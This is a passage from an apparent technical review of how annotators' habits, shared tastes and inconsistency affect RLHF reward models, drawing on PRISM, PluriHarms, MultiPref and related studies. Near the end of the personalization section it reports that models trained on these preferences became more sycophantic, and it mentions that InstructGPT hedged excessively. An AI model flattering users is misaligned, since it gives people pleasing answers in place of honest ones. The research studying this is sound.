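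*Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (2025) describes this as confounding, because users' aims affect both the prompts they write and the responses they choose. Suppose programmers write nearly all the prompts about code and like terse answers. The reward model will learn that answers about code should be terse, and labels from other people on other subjects won't correct this. When a beginner asks for help with code, the model will favor an answer that is too short. The effective number of annotators for a subject depends on how many people labeled it, so a project with a thousand annotators may have only five for Portuguese contract law.

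Survey researchers face the same difficulty when an interviewer works in only one district, because they can't tell whether unusual results come from the interviewer or the district. Random assignment solves this, but *Interviewer effects on non-response propensity in longitudinal surveys* explains that sending interviewers to random households would cost too much. It instead relies on partial overlap, where some interviewers work in several districts and some districts have several interviewers. Annotators work on screens, so developers can assign prompts at random for almost nothing. They can also ask someone other than the prompt's writer to choose the response, although that person may misunderstand what the writer wanted.

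Giving a model information about annotators doesn't solve the problem of predicting new people's ratings. *Beyond Demographics* (2025) trained language models to predict how individuals would rate texts. For people outside the training data, adding annotator IDs, demographic details or both gave negligible gains over the text alone. A new person's ID can't help, but the researchers were surprised that demographic details didn't either. The models could predict almost nothing about new annotators beyond what annotators in general had in common.

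### What the whole pool shares

Adding annotators can't remove a taste they all share, just as adding a third boss can't remove a source effect common to bosses.

One reason contractors share tastes is that they follow the same instructions. Ouyang and colleagues noticed that InstructGPT hedged too much. Its answer to a question about what happens when someone fires a cannonball at a pumpkin was that there was no way to predict the result accurately. They suspected this was partly because they had told contractors to reward humility about what one knows. If so, the reward model had learned the contractors' judgments correctly. Holding out a fifth of the contractors wouldn't reveal the problem, because that fifth had read the same instructions.

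Recruitment is another source of shared preferences among raters. Ouyang and colleagues selected their training contractors partly for agreement with the researchers' own rankings, with a soft cutoff of 75%. Bai and colleagues didn't select for agreement, but their crowdworkers still shared failings, such as often preferring responses with broken web links.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) argue in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* that stressful working conditions could also change what annotators reward. If stress shifted all their labels in the same direction, averaging would not remove the shift. So far this is a hypothesis with a plan for testing it, and direct evidence about strain comes mostly from content moderation, not from ranking responses.

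Researchers need two pools that judge the same responses to measure what a pool shares. *Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) used MultiPref, where two crowdworkers and two screened experts labeled each pair. In 2,885 pairs, the two crowdworkers agreed with each other and so did the two experts, but the two groups chose opposite winners in 9.2% of those pairs.

That figure alone doesn't show that the pools differ. Suppose both came from one population in which, for every pair, 80% of people prefer the same response. If two annotators from each pool judged every pair and there were no ties, both pools would be unanimous on 46% of pairs, and on 11% of those they would choose opposite winners by chance. A fair comparison would also split annotators from a single pool into two groups and count the reversals between them.

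Jha has somewhat better evidence from three language models used as judges. Each agreed with the crowdworkers' majority more often than with the experts', by 4 to 7 points. If the pools were interchangeable, the judges should agree with both about equally often. The differences between the pools nearly vanished in the overall results, where both ranked six AI models in the same order. But Jha estimates that with ten models, switching pools would change the ranking 86% of the time.

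Even a small pool effect limits how much developers can learn from a large data set about people outside the pool. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) applies the design effect to labels that all belong to one cluster. If the cluster is the whole pool, and 1% of the variance in labels depends on which pool the developer hired, then 40,000 labels from one pool are worth fewer than 100 labels each from a separately hired pool. Developers would then learn far more by adding a second vendor with independently written instructions than by collecting another 40,000 labels from the first.

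Reward models have strong leanings that could come from tastes that annotators share. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) reports that reward models and model judges preferred structured responses in 89.5% of test pairs and verbose ones in 60.1%, and it traces these leanings to the training data. But for vague or jargon-filled responses, the models' preferences differed from people's more than half the time. Some of the leanings may therefore exaggerate small differences in the labels, in which case a better choice of annotators would only partly fix them.

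Developers want annotators to share some leanings, such as penalizing lies because the instructions say so. A shared leaning is an error if the developer didn't mean to teach it, but outsiders often can't tell what the developer intended. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) finds that technical reports often give only partial reasons, or none, for how developers chose their annotators, instructed them and combined their labels.

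## PRISM: correcting each annotator's use of a 0-100 scale

Pooling averages out annotators' habits without anyone having to measure them. A developer who knows who gave each score can instead estimate each annotator's habits and correct for them. This makes most sense when annotators score responses on a scale, because leniency affects those scores but cancels out in comparisons.

### 1,500 people rating their own conversations

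PRISM is one of the few public data sets that allow such a correction. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people from 75 countries to talk to 21 language models. They asked each person to have six conversations: two about anything, two about something connected with the person's values, and two about a controversial subject.

The person wrote an opening message, and up to four randomly chosen models answered it. The person then scored each answer by moving a slider between "Terrible" and "Perfect". The software recorded the position as a number from 1 to 100 but didn't show it. The model with the highest score continued the conversation, giving two answers at each turn, and the person scored those too. This produced 68,371 scores, about 46 per person.

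Kirk and colleagues chose a slider because scores show how strongly someone prefers an answer, and because researchers can turn scores into rankings but not the reverse. *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation* (2026) reports that participants gave the answers they chose an average score of 81.7 and the other answers an average of 54.1.

The drawback of a 0-100 scale is that annotators have to decide what the numbers mean. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (2025) argues for collecting preference strength but concedes that annotators often don't know how to put a number on quality. PRISM's scores cluster at 1 and 100, the ends of the slider, and at 50, its starting position.

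### A severe annotator or a bad set of answers?

Suppose one participant's scores average 75 and another's average 45. The second participant may be more severe, but Kirk and colleagues point out that this person may instead come from a community whose questions all the models answer badly. They conclude that their data can't distinguish these explanations. Subtracting each participant's average would remove differences in severity, but it would also remove justified complaints about the models.

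Each rater in PRISM scores a different set of responses. *Same Words, Different Judgments* (2026) notes that this is because the person who starts a conversation also rates it. The manager studies had the reverse problem, since each manager had a different set of raters. In PRISM, refusals scored about 9 points lower than comparable answers, so someone who likes to ask about subjects that models avoid will look severe. Someone who keeps conversations going will look lenient, because every later answer comes from a model that person has already picked as the best.

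People also differ when they score the same material. In 40 cases, at least two participants happened to send the same message and received exactly the same answer. Their highest and lowest scores were 35.4 points apart on average, compared with 5.8 points when one person scored identical answers. Three people asked whether God exists and got the one-word answer "yes", which they scored 71, 17 and 17. Even with identical material, a score of 17 could reflect either severe scoring or disbelief in God.

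Having everyone rate the same material removes part of the ambiguity. In *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), 100 people rated the harmfulness of the same 150 requests to an AI system on a scale from 0 to 100. If one person gives higher ratings overall, the choice of requests can't be the reason. But that person may still have a stricter view of harm, which is a difference in values and not just in how they use the scale.

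### One line per annotator

Raj starts with an ordinary reward model, trained on PRISM preferences pooled across participants, and adds a correction for each annotator. The correction assumes that annotator $j$'s score for response $i$ follows a straight line:

$$s_{ji} = \alpha_j \hat{r}_i + \beta_j + \varepsilon_{ji}$$

Here $\hat{r}_i$ is the reward model's score for the response. The offset $\beta_j$ measures how high the annotator's scores are in general, and the slope $\alpha_j$ is the number of slider points the annotator adds for each extra point of reward. The remainder $\varepsilon_{ji}$ contains everything else, including the annotator's personal tastes. Raj centers the reward model's scores within each annotator's ratings, which makes the fitted offset equal to that annotator's average score. The offset therefore depends partly on which responses the annotator happened to see.

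Ordinary least squares gives a line for each annotator, but a line fitted to six ratings is unreliable. Raj therefore estimates the true variance of the offsets, $\tau^2$, by subtracting the variance that sampling error alone would produce from the variance of the fitted offsets.

The last step is shrinkage, which pulls each annotator's offset toward the average offset $\bar{\beta}$:

$$\beta_j^{\text{shrunk}} = \omega_j \hat{\beta}_j + (1-\omega_j)\bar{\beta}, \qquad \omega_j = \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + V_j}$$

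The sampling variance of annotator $j$'s fitted offset is $V_j = \sigma^2/n_j$, where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of single scores around the line and $n_j$ is the annotator's number of ratings. The same procedure applies to the slopes, with their own $\tau^2$ and a sampling variance of $\sigma^2/n_j$ divided by the variance of the reward model's scores for that annotator's responses.

The weight balances two kinds of error. Giving the annotator's own offset weight $\omega$ adds $\omega^2 V$ of sampling error, and giving the average the remaining weight adds $(1-\omega)^2\tau^2$, because the annotator probably isn't average. The sum is smallest when $\omega = \tau^2/(\tau^2+V)$. This is also a generalizability coefficient in which annotators, rather than the responses they rate, are being measured. It gives the share of the variance in annotators' average scores that would recur with new responses.

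### Six ratings and 144 ratings

Raj estimates that the annotators' offsets in PRISM have a true variance of 115.7, or a standard deviation of about 11 points. Single scores have a standard deviation of 23.5 points around the line, a variance of 552. Each annotator in the analysis gave between 6 and 144 ratings.

Two hypothetical annotators, one at each extreme, both have a fitted offset of 80 (the average is 60) and a fitted slope of 20 (the average is 10). The slope weights below assume that the reward model's scores have a variance of 1 within each annotator's ratings, which is roughly what Raj's figures imply.

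| | 6 ratings | 144 ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling variance of the offset | 92.0 | 3.8 |
| Weight on the annotator's own offset | 0.56 | 0.97 |
| Offset after shrinkage | 71.1 | 79.4 |
| Weight on the annotator's own slope | 0.22 | 0.87 |
| Slope after shrinkage | 12.2 | 18.7 |
| Predicted score for a response one point above average | 83 | 98 |

Without shrinkage, both annotators' lines would predict a score of 100 for that response, which is an extreme prediction to base on six ratings. The correction gives a weight of a little over half to the offset estimated from those ratings, and less than a quarter to the slope, because slopes are harder to estimate and vary less between annotators.

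For the annotator with six ratings, the expected squared error in the offset is 92 with the annotator's own line, 116 with the average line, and 51 with a mixture of the two. For the annotator with 144 ratings, the mixture barely reduces the error, from 3.8 with the annotator's own line to 3.7.

### What the correction achieved on PRISM

Raj tested the correction on 1,394 annotators by repeatedly hiding a fifth of each person's ratings and predicting them from lines fitted to the rest. The typical error in the table is the root mean squared error, in slider points.

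| Prediction | Typical error | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model without calibration | 27.13 | +6.3% |
| One line for everyone | 25.52 | – |
| A separate line for each annotator | 23.73 | −7.02% |
| Separate lines with shrinkage | 23.33 | −8.58% |

Most of the improvement comes from giving each annotator a separate line. Shrinkage adds only about a point and a half, since an annotator with the average 46 ratings already gets a weight of about 0.9 on the offset. It matters much more for annotators with few ratings. Without shrinkage, separate lines need 20 ratings per annotator to match a common line, whereas shrunken lines do better than the common line at five. With three ratings, shrunken lines also do worse than a common line. In theory that shouldn't happen on average, so the variance estimates or the straight-line assumption probably fail in such small samples.

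Nearly all of the improvement comes from correcting the offset. Correcting it alone reduces the error by 7.46%, while correcting only the slope reduces it by 0.74%. Correcting the offset helps even when Raj shuffles the reward model's scores so that they carry no information, because an annotator's average score helps predict that annotator's other scores regardless of what the responses say.

The squared error falls from about 651 to 544, or by 16%. Knowing every offset perfectly would reduce it by about 116. Leniency therefore accounts for a modest part of the pooled reward model's error in predicting individuals' scores. The other five-sixths must come from personal tastes, inconsistency and aspects of quality that the reward model misses. Those missed aspects could be a large part of the error. In *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation*, a model judge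 scored the answers that participants chose only about 5 points higher than the rest, while the participants' own scores differed by about 28.

Some of the apparent leniency belongs to particular conversations. In a stricter test, Raj hides whole conversations instead of random ratings, and the gain falls from 8.58% to 5.88%. The gain from the offset alone falls from 7.46% to 4.70%, so more than a third of the offset's benefit depends on having seen other scores from the same conversation. Those scores share a subject, a favored model and perhaps a mood. The 5.88% is a better guide to how the correction would perform on an annotator's next conversation. Predicting each person's later ratings from earlier ones gives 7.55%, but that split can still put ratings from one conversation on both sides.

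On PluriHarms, where everyone rated the same requests, correcting both offset and slope reduced the error by 9.66%. Differences between annotators there can't come from different material, so the PRISM result is unlikely to be entirely due to what people saw. However, correcting only the offset or only the slope made predictions worse on PluriHarms. This is hard to reconcile with the PRISM results and suggests that the division between offset and slope may not hold for other data.

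The correction made predictions better for 1,002 annotators and worse for 392, or 28%, which the average does not show. Results varied most among people with few ratings, whom shrinkage pulls most strongly toward the average. Shrinkage should help a randomly chosen annotator, but it is likely to hurt one whose unusual scores are genuine. If people from a small community also tend to give few ratings, the correction will make them look more like everyone else than they are. Raj recommends checking for this when decisions depend on such people.

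### Knowing the group is not knowing the person

If older people or people from certain countries scored more severely, developers could correct for leniency without tracking individuals. Raj tested six background characteristics, including age, gender, region and education, against the annotators' offsets and slopes. Only the link between gender and the offset remained significant after a correction for multiple tests, and gender explained 1.8% of the variance in offsets.

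In PluriHarms, annotators' demographic and psychological traits explained 2.3% of the variance in harm ratings, or 6.9% when Li and colleagues allowed the traits to interact. These figures slightly understate the traits' importance, because much of the variance comes from differences between the requests, which facts about annotators can't explain.

Group differences can still be real. In PRISM, one model ranked seven places higher among participants in Africa than overall, though such rankings are sensitive to who is in the sample. *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of research on annotator disagreement, finds that characteristics such as race and political orientation affect judgments in socially charged tasks like labeling toxic language, but warns against inferring an individual's judgments from a group's. Two groups' averages can differ by several points while people within each group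 differ by far more.

A person's past choices are more informative than their demographics. In *P-GenRM*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) asked a language model to guess which of two PRISM answers a participant preferred. It was right 52.0% of the time without any information about the person, 53.0% with demographics and 56.2% with earlier preferences. In *Beyond Demographics*, neither demographics nor identity helped with predictions for new people, so a developer who wants to correct for an annotator's habits has little choice but to collect some ratings from that annotator.

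### Why accuracy stays at 68.34%

Developers usually judge a reward model by how often it picks the response that people preferred. On PRISM, Raj's correction leaves this accuracy at exactly 68.34%, because offsets and positive slopes don't change the order of an annotator's scores. One of the 1,394 annotators had a slightly negative slope after shrinkage, but this didn't change the measured accuracy.

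The correction can therefore help only when the size of a score matters as well as the order, so unchanged accuracy is not evidence against it.

Correcting for annotators' offsets matters most clearly when comparing scores from different annotators. Suppose a severe annotator, who scores 15 points below average, gives one response a 60, and a lenient annotator, who scores 10 points above average, gives another a 70. Removing the offsets changes the scores to 75 and 60, which reverses their order. The correction also matters when scores are compared with a fixed standard, such as a minimum of 65 for entering a training set. But if the severe annotator did see worse responses, the correction introduces an error.

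Slopes matter when developers add up scores for several qualities. Suppose one annotator scores accuracy and uses 20 points for each unit of difference, while another scores brevity and uses 5. Accuracy then counts four times as much as brevity in the total, although nobody chose that weighting. A response that is one unit more accurate than its rival but two units less brief comes out 10 points ahead. If both annotators used 10 points per unit, it would be 10 points behind.

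The size of score gaps also affects training, because a wrong slope makes the Bradley-Terry model too confident or too cautious about an annotator's choices. Raj reports that the correction reduced the average Bradley-Terry loss, which penalizes confident mistakes most, by 5.7% on hidden pairs. The loss on a typical pair hardly changed, and a minority of annotators accounted for the gain. Raj links the gain to annotators with unusual offsets, but an offset cancels when one annotator judges both responses, so unusual slopes seem a more likely cause.

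Nearly all of the 8.58% comes from the offset, which ordinary training on comparisons removes anyway. Only the slope's contribution, about one percentage point, carries over to such training, so the 8.58% doesn't measure how much better a reward model could become.

Raj also trained a language model against a reward model with and without the correction. Without it, the language model collapsed once training had moved it a certain distance from its starting point, while the corrected version did not collapse. This result is plausible because rescaling rewards changes how strongly training optimizes for them, but a single experiment with one pair of models can't show that the annotators' individual slopes made the difference.

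### Where it failed, and an unexpectedly large gain

Raj derived a formula that predicts from a short pilot how much the correction will help. On four data sets with continuous ratings, its predictions were within 0.2 percentage points of the actual gain. On MultiPref, it predicted a gain of 17.96%, but the actual gain was 0.47%. Raj attributes the error to the labels, which take only a few values and don't follow the bell-shaped distribution that the method assumes. Another, simpler reason may be that MultiPref's annotators compare responses, which leaves no leniency to correct.

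The method also failed with some language models. HelpSteer2 doesn't identify its annotators, so Raj treated its five rated qualities, such as coherence and verbosity, as if they were five raters. With reward models trained to predict coherence, the correction reduced the error in coherence scores by 42% for Phi-3-medium but nearly tripled it for Llama-3-8B and more than doubled it for Yi-1.5-34B. Those last two reward models gave almost the same score to everything, so fitting a line to their predictions could help little. When Raj trained the same models on verbosity instead, the correction again reduced the error in coherence by more than 40%. These results are better evidence about fragile reward models than about human raters. On PRISM and PluriHarms, the correction helped with all three reward models Raj tried.

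Raj separately used the corrected reward to relabel PRISM's preference pairs, then trained new language models on the new labels. Llama-3-8B's accuracy at predicting the preferences of people outside the training data rose by 8.8 percentage points in a single run, and Mistral-7B's rose by an average of 12.9 points over seven runs. These are large gains for a task on which pooled models are right less than 70% of the time.

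The correction itself probably doesn't produce the benefit, though. If both responses in a pair get the same annotator's offset and positive slope, the corrected and uncorrected rewards favor the same response and give the same new label. The benefit more likely comes from pooling again, because relabeling replaces one person's choice with the prediction of a reward model that has learned from more than a thousand people. Relabeling the pairs with the uncorrected reward model would show whether the correction contributes anything.

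### Modeling tastes as well as scales

A straight line for each annotator can't represent the rater-by-item interaction. If one participant likes blunt answers and another likes diplomatic ones, no offset or slope will make the reward model rank the same two answers differently for them. Methods that model each user's tastes try to produce these different rankings.

In P-GenRM, a language model reads a user's earlier choices and any preferences the user has stated, then writes a short description of the user and a list of criteria for the current question. The model scores the candidate answers against those criteria. Zhang, Lin and colleagues compared P-GenRM with other methods on PRISM conversations that Ryan and colleagues had selected in 2025 as difficult and highly suitable for personalization.

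| Method (8-billion-parameter models) | Preferred answer picked |
|---|---|
| PAL, which describes each user as a mixture of a few typical users | 56.7% |
| VPL, which infers a hidden profile from a user's choices | 58.3% |
| One pooled reward model | 63.3% |
| P-GenRM | 65.3% |
| P-GenRM, averaging 24 scores per answer | 68.1% |

Two of the methods built for personal tastes did worse than the pooled reward model, which uses no information about the user. With only a few dozen noisy choices per person, a flexible model can easily learn tastes that aren't there, just as a line fitted to six ratings can follow noise. P-GenRM beats the pooled model by two points, or by almost five if it scores each answer 24 times, 16 using the user's own history and 8 using the histories of similar users. Scoring 32 times using only the user's own history reaches 67.7%, nearly as high, so much of the extra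 gain probably comes from averaging out inconsistency in the model's scores.

Taste models can also predict scores. In Raj's strict test, which hid whole conversations, P-GenRM combined with fitted lines for groups of similar users reduced the error by 8.13%, compared with 5.88% for the simple correction. On PluriHarms, Li and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 an annotator's ratings of 100 requests and asked it to predict the other 50. Its average error was 19.6 points, compared with 25.4 when they gave it everyone's average ratings instead. That improvement reflects both leniency and taste, but it is large enough to suggest that a model can learn annotators' views about harm from examples.

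The most direct test is *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which invited 530 PRISM participants back two years later to talk to four models without knowing which was which. The first was an ordinary Llama model with 8 billion parameters. The second was the same model trained further on everyone's PRISM preferences, and the third also learned a separate profile for each participant. The fourth received a written description of the participant in its instructions.

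Participants rated the model with learned profiles 5.8 points higher than the ordinary one on a scale from 0 to 100. But they also rated the model trained on pooled preferences 4.3 points higher than the ordinary one, so the individual profiles added only about 1.5 points. Written descriptions lowered the ratings by 3.6 points, largely because the model that used them gave shorter answers.

People's tastes may differ more than the small gain suggests, because the profiles relied on a few dozen scores from two years earlier and a better method might extract more from them. Still, for the typical participant, three-quarters of the benefit came from other people's preferences. Under both kinds of training, the models also learned from those preferences to give more sycophantic answers, and participants rated sycophantic conversations higher even after the researchers adjusted for length. Correcting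 each annotator's scale can't remove a liking for flattery that most annotators share, and a model of individual tastes may cater to it more precisely.

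## Repeated and related judgments: separating stable taste from inconsistency

A model of an annotator's personal taste can work only if that taste is stable across judgments. Disagreement between annotators doesn't show that their tastes are stable, because careless clicking also produces disagreement. To test for stability, researchers need at least two judgments from the same person, either of the same responses or of closely related ones.

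### One correlation of 0.40, three explanations

Suppose two people's scores for the same set of responses correlate at 0.40, and each person's scores correlate at 0.80 with their own scores a few weeks later. Quality then accounts for 40% of the variance in scores, lasting personal taste for another 40%, and noise for the remaining 20%.

The same correlation of 0.40 between people could arise either with no lasting personal taste or with no noise. The last two columns of the table show how often a perfect model could predict which of two random responses a person will pick on a given day, calculated with the earlier formula for converting correlations into agreement.

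| Correlation with oneself | Shared | Stable and personal | Noise | Best accuracy with one score for everyone | Best accuracy knowing the person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0.40 | 0 | 0.60 | 72% | 72% |
| 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 72% | 85% |
| 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0 | 72% | 100% |

Developers who know only that annotators' judgments correlate at 0.40 therefore can't tell whether modeling individual tastes could add 28 points of accuracy or none.

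In performance appraisal, too, raters agree with themselves more than with each other. *Comparative analysis of the reliability of job performance ratings*, the source of the 0.52 for supervisors, found this in all cases and warned researchers not to use the higher, within-rater figure when correcting for error. In the example, dividing by the square root of 0.80 instead of 0.40 would count a supervisor's personal view of an employee as part of the employee's performance.

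### Asking annotators the same question twice

Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2023), in *Consistency is Key*, searched more than 80,000 papers on language processing and found only 56 that reported how often annotators agreed with themselves. They then had 16 crowdworkers label 50 items in each of four tasks and label them again two weeks later.

| Task | Agreement between two people | Agreement with oneself | Self-disagreement as a share of disagreement between people |
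|---|---|---|---|
| Is the text offensive? | 68.3% | 74.4% | 81% |
| Is it positive, negative or objective? | 63.6% | 69.2% | 85% |
| Does one sentence follow from another? | 58.6% | 72.6% | 66% |
| Does a word refer to something? | 76.2% | 80.5% | 82% |
| All four | 66.7% | 74.2% | 77% |

Overall, people disagreed with each other on 33.3% of items and with themselves on 25.8%, so about three-quarters of the disagreement would have appeared even if the same person had answered both times. The researchers had expected more stable personal views on offensiveness and sentiment than on the two linguistic tasks, but the share of disagreement due to such views was largest for judging whether one sentence follows from another.

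These items were probably harder than average, because the researchers chose ones on which earlier annotators had disagreed. But the result is not an outlier. *Temporal and Second Language Influence on Intra-Annotator Agreement and Stability* (Abercrombie, Hovy and Prabhakaran, 2023) had already reported self-agreement of 74.5% for hate speech.

All the annotators were inconsistent, not just a few careless ones. Individual self-agreement ranged only from 67.5% to 81.5%, and with 200 repeated items per person, chance alone would produce about half of the variance between annotators, so dropping the least consistent ones would have removed little noise.

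Abercrombie and colleagues also hoped to use agreement rates to diagnose individual items. An item is presumably subjective if people disagree with each other but not with themselves, and ambiguous or difficult if they also disagree with themselves. Two researchers classified the items by reading them, but their classifications had no significant relation to either rate, and they agreed poorly with each other, with kappas between 0.02 and 0.47. These results are a reason to be cautious about the causes that Zhang, Wang and colleagues inferred by reading diverging pairs.

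The best interval between the two rounds is uncertain. A short interval lets people answer from memory, while a long one gives them time to change their minds, and those real changes are then counted as noise. Two older studies in the review found that self-agreement fell as the interval grew.

### Repeated preferences between AI responses

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) tested repeat judgments of the kind used to train reward models. In the study, 87 people compared pairs of answers to their own past ChatGPT queries, with one answer written with access to personal information about them and the other without. Three days later, ten of them judged 75 of their pairs again. They preferred the same response 68.0% of the time. The rate was 73.9% when they had first called that response "much better" and 58.6% when they had called it "slightly better".

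Participants answered "about the same" in 18% of the main judgments. The 32% inconsistency rate includes changes from a preference to a tie, so outright reversals were less common. The gap between strong and slight preferences is plausible, but with so few comparisons its margin of error is about 22 points. The researchers still kept only the strong preferences for their reward model, which left 291 of 673. Because people judged answers to their own queries, nobody else judged the same pairs, so we can't tell how much of the consistent part was personal.

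Other evidence points to more stable views. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated how similar two responses were on a five-point scale, then rated some pairs again after a substantial delay and in reversed order. Their ratings changed by only 0.21 to 0.33 points on average, although agreement between annotators was modest, with alphas from 0.33 for meaning to 0.61 for form. Unlike alpha, this average change is not corrected for chance. If annotators gave only 4s and 5s, random ratings would change by just half a point on average.

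Stable tastes can also show up as a pattern across different items. An annotator who picks the shorter response in 90 of 100 pairs evidently likes brevity, even if no pair was repeated. A case study in *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) attributes disagreement largely to such steady tendencies and to pairs of annotators who consistently agreed or diverged. However, a pattern can't show whether a one-off dislike was real or a slip, so checking that requires giving the annotator the same item again.

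*Aligning Intraobserver Agreement by Transitivity* (2020) proposes a cheaper check that looks for cycles in an annotator's preferences. An annotator who prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A has been inconsistent, unless the criterion changed between choices, say from grammar to fluency. The check misses a lot of inconsistency, because even choosing at random among the three pairs produces a cycle only a quarter of the time. It also can't work when annotators rank several responses at once, as InstructGPT's contractors did, because a ranking cannot contain a cycle.

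### Removing slips from a split vote

Researchers can also use repeated judgments to correct labels without excluding any annotators. *The Disagreement Deconvolution* (Gordon, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) defines an annotator's primary label as the one that person would give most often if asked many times, then estimates how often labels differ from it. Many data sets allow this estimate because they repeat some questions to check that annotators are paying attention.

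A simple version of the arithmetic shows what the correction does. Suppose there are two possible labels and everyone departs from their primary label with probability $f$. One person's two answers then match with probability $(1-f)^2 + f^2$, so self-agreement of 74.2% implies that $f$ is about 0.15. If a share $v$ of the votes go to one label, the share of people whose primary label it is comes to

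$$p = \frac{v - f}{1 - 2f}$$

With $f = 0.15$, an 80 to 20 vote implies that opinion is divided 93 to 7. With $f = 0.20$, the same vote implies no minority at all. A small error in the estimate of $f$ can therefore hide a real minority or indicate one that doesn't exist.

Gordon and colleagues found that a lot of disagreement about toxic comments remains after the correction. Models had scored as high as 0.95 on a popular test, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. But even a model that reproduced every majority label would score only 0.73 against annotators' primary labels.

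Primary labels suit yes-or-no decisions such as whether to delete a comment, but they discard information that a reward model needs. An annotator who would pick A over B 60% of the time has the same primary label as one who would pick it 99% of the time. Some inconsistency reflects a weak preference, and the Bradley-Terry model uses this kind of variation to estimate how much better one response is than the other.

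*NUTMEG* (Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens, 2025) uses annotators' backgrounds to remove noisy labels while keeping systematic disagreements. On synthetic data, it recovered the true labels better than traditional ways of combining votes. It should work best where groups differ consistently. But in PluriHarms, annotators' traits explained little of the variance, so a method that relies on backgrounds could easily mistake individual tastes for noise.

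### Four kinds of response

Dividing annotators' responses into noise and taste may be too simple. In *Position* (International Conference on Machine Learning, 2026), Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues draw on sixty years of survey research showing that people often answer questions they have no opinion on. They divide annotators' responses into four kinds and propose how to handle each.

| Kind of response | What lies behind it | Proposed treatment |
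|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | The annotator has no preference but has to answer | Exclude it or give it less weight |
| Constructed preference | The annotator forms a view on the spot from whatever stands out | Improve the question and interpret the answer cautiously |
| Measurement artifact | The annotator misreads the response or the scale | Fix the task or screen annotators |
| Genuine preference | The annotator has a real view, perhaps not fully settled | Train on it, and represent differences between people |

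The researchers looked in PRISM for cases where a participant had given the same answer from the same model scores at least 15 points apart. They found 44 and classified 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as artifacts and one as genuine. One participant scored a routine reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. Another gave 87 and then 54 to a noncommittal answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model, perhaps because it first seemed balanced and later evasive.

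The researchers classified only inconsistent scores, so the 57% share of non-attitudes applies to those cases and not to PRISM as a whole. Across all repeats, the same person's scores for identical answers differed by just 5.8 points on average.

The classification also depends on the researchers' judgments about what people could plausibly care about. They counted all 18 cases involving greetings and similar pleasantries as non-attitudes, mainly because they could think of no reason to rate such replies differently. Several examples include a score of exactly 50, where PRISM's slider started. Some participants may have left it there, which would make those cases artifacts.

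Ghafouri and colleagues also report that the median PRISM participant gave conflicting scores to more than half of the similar pairs they rated. This is probably weak evidence of inconsistency, because the pairs seem to be answers to the same opening message, and participants were supposed to score those answers differently. The figure appears to come from about 44,000 pairs matched by prompt, roughly the number produced by pairing up the four answers to each opening message.

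### Two wordings of one request

No annotator in PluriHarms rated the same request twice, so the researchers found seven pairs of similar requests and judged three of the pairs equivalent. In 16.7% of cases, an annotator's ratings of two equivalent requests differed by more than 30 points out of 100.

Some pairs provide stronger evidence than others. Two requests for help with overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems received average ratings of 79.6 and 64.7. Annotators as a group evidently saw a difference, so the requests may not have been equivalent. Two questions about finding weaknesses in software provide better evidence, because they averaged 48.2 and 49.3, yet 22.2% of annotators rated them more than 30 points apart. If the wording had changed the meaning in the same way for everyone, the averages would have differed too.

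### Careful readers can look inconsistent

To measure each annotator's consistency, Ghafouri and colleagues grouped the PluriHarms requests into themes such as child harm and privacy, using labels on which three language models agreed. For each theme with at least five requests, they calculated

$$\text{inconsistency} = \frac{\text{variance of the annotator's ratings within the theme}}{\text{expected variance of as many of the annotator's ratings chosen at random}}$$

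A value near 1 means the annotator's ratings vary as much within a theme as across themes. Most annotators averaged below 1. The averages across all annotators formed a continuous spread, with no separate group of bad annotators, and demographic and psychological traits barely predicted an annotator's average.

Requests on one theme can differ greatly in how harmful they are. Li and colleagues designed PluriHarms to include this variation. They had a language model write 11 versions of each of 5,692 requests, from harmless to clearly harmful, and then selected 150. People's ratings followed the intended levels fairly well, with a correlation of 0.59.

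Suppose one annotator reads each request closely and gives ratings of 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90 to five requests about children, then gives the same ratings to five about money. This annotator's inconsistency is about 1. Another annotator gives 90 to every request about children and 20 to every request about money, for an inconsistency of 0. By this measure the second annotator is more reliable, although that person may have reacted only to the topic.

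The top of the scale could have a similar effect. If a strict annotator gives 100 to every request on a serious theme, those ratings have no variance, however different the requests are.

### Who is left after filtering

The paper's summary reports that filtering out inconsistent annotators changes the majority verdict on 18.6% of requests and shifts average ratings by about 13 points. Both figures overstate the effect of the filter.

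The 13.19 points is the difference between the more consistent half of the annotators and the less consistent half. Dropping one half would move the overall average by only about half that, or 6.6 points. The verdicts on whether each request was harmful came from majority votes among five annotators, drawn repeatedly. Drawing only from the consistent half changed 17 of the 150 verdicts, or 11.3%, and drawing only from the inconsistent half changed 11. The 18.6% seems to be the sum of the two, but nobody would apply both filters. PluriHarms also takes 64% of its requests from the middle of the harm range, where verdicts change easily, so verdicts on ordinary data would probably change less.

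The direction of the shift is more worrying than its size, because inconsistent annotators tended to give lower harm ratings (the correlation between an annotator's inconsistency and average rating was −0.65). Ghafouri and colleagues take this to mean that unstable judgments bias the results toward permissiveness. But if permissive annotators vary their ratings because they consider each request separately, filtering them out removes a viewpoint and leaves a stricter pool that appears more reliable. Asking the same people to rate the same requests again would help decide between these explanations, because annotators with a stable permissive view should give similar ratings both times. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that nobody yet knows whether such filtering improves a reward model.

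They do recommend true repeats for future data sets. Repeating 5% of a 10,000-label project would add $250 to its $5,000 cost, with at least 20 other items between a question and its repeat. They suggest at least 15 to 20 repeats per annotator, which seems too few for judging individuals. With 20 repeats, an annotator whose true self-agreement is 74% could easily score anywhere from 55% to 93%. Pooling all 500 repeats would give the average self-agreement across annotators to within about four points, which is enough to estimate how much of the disagreement is noise.

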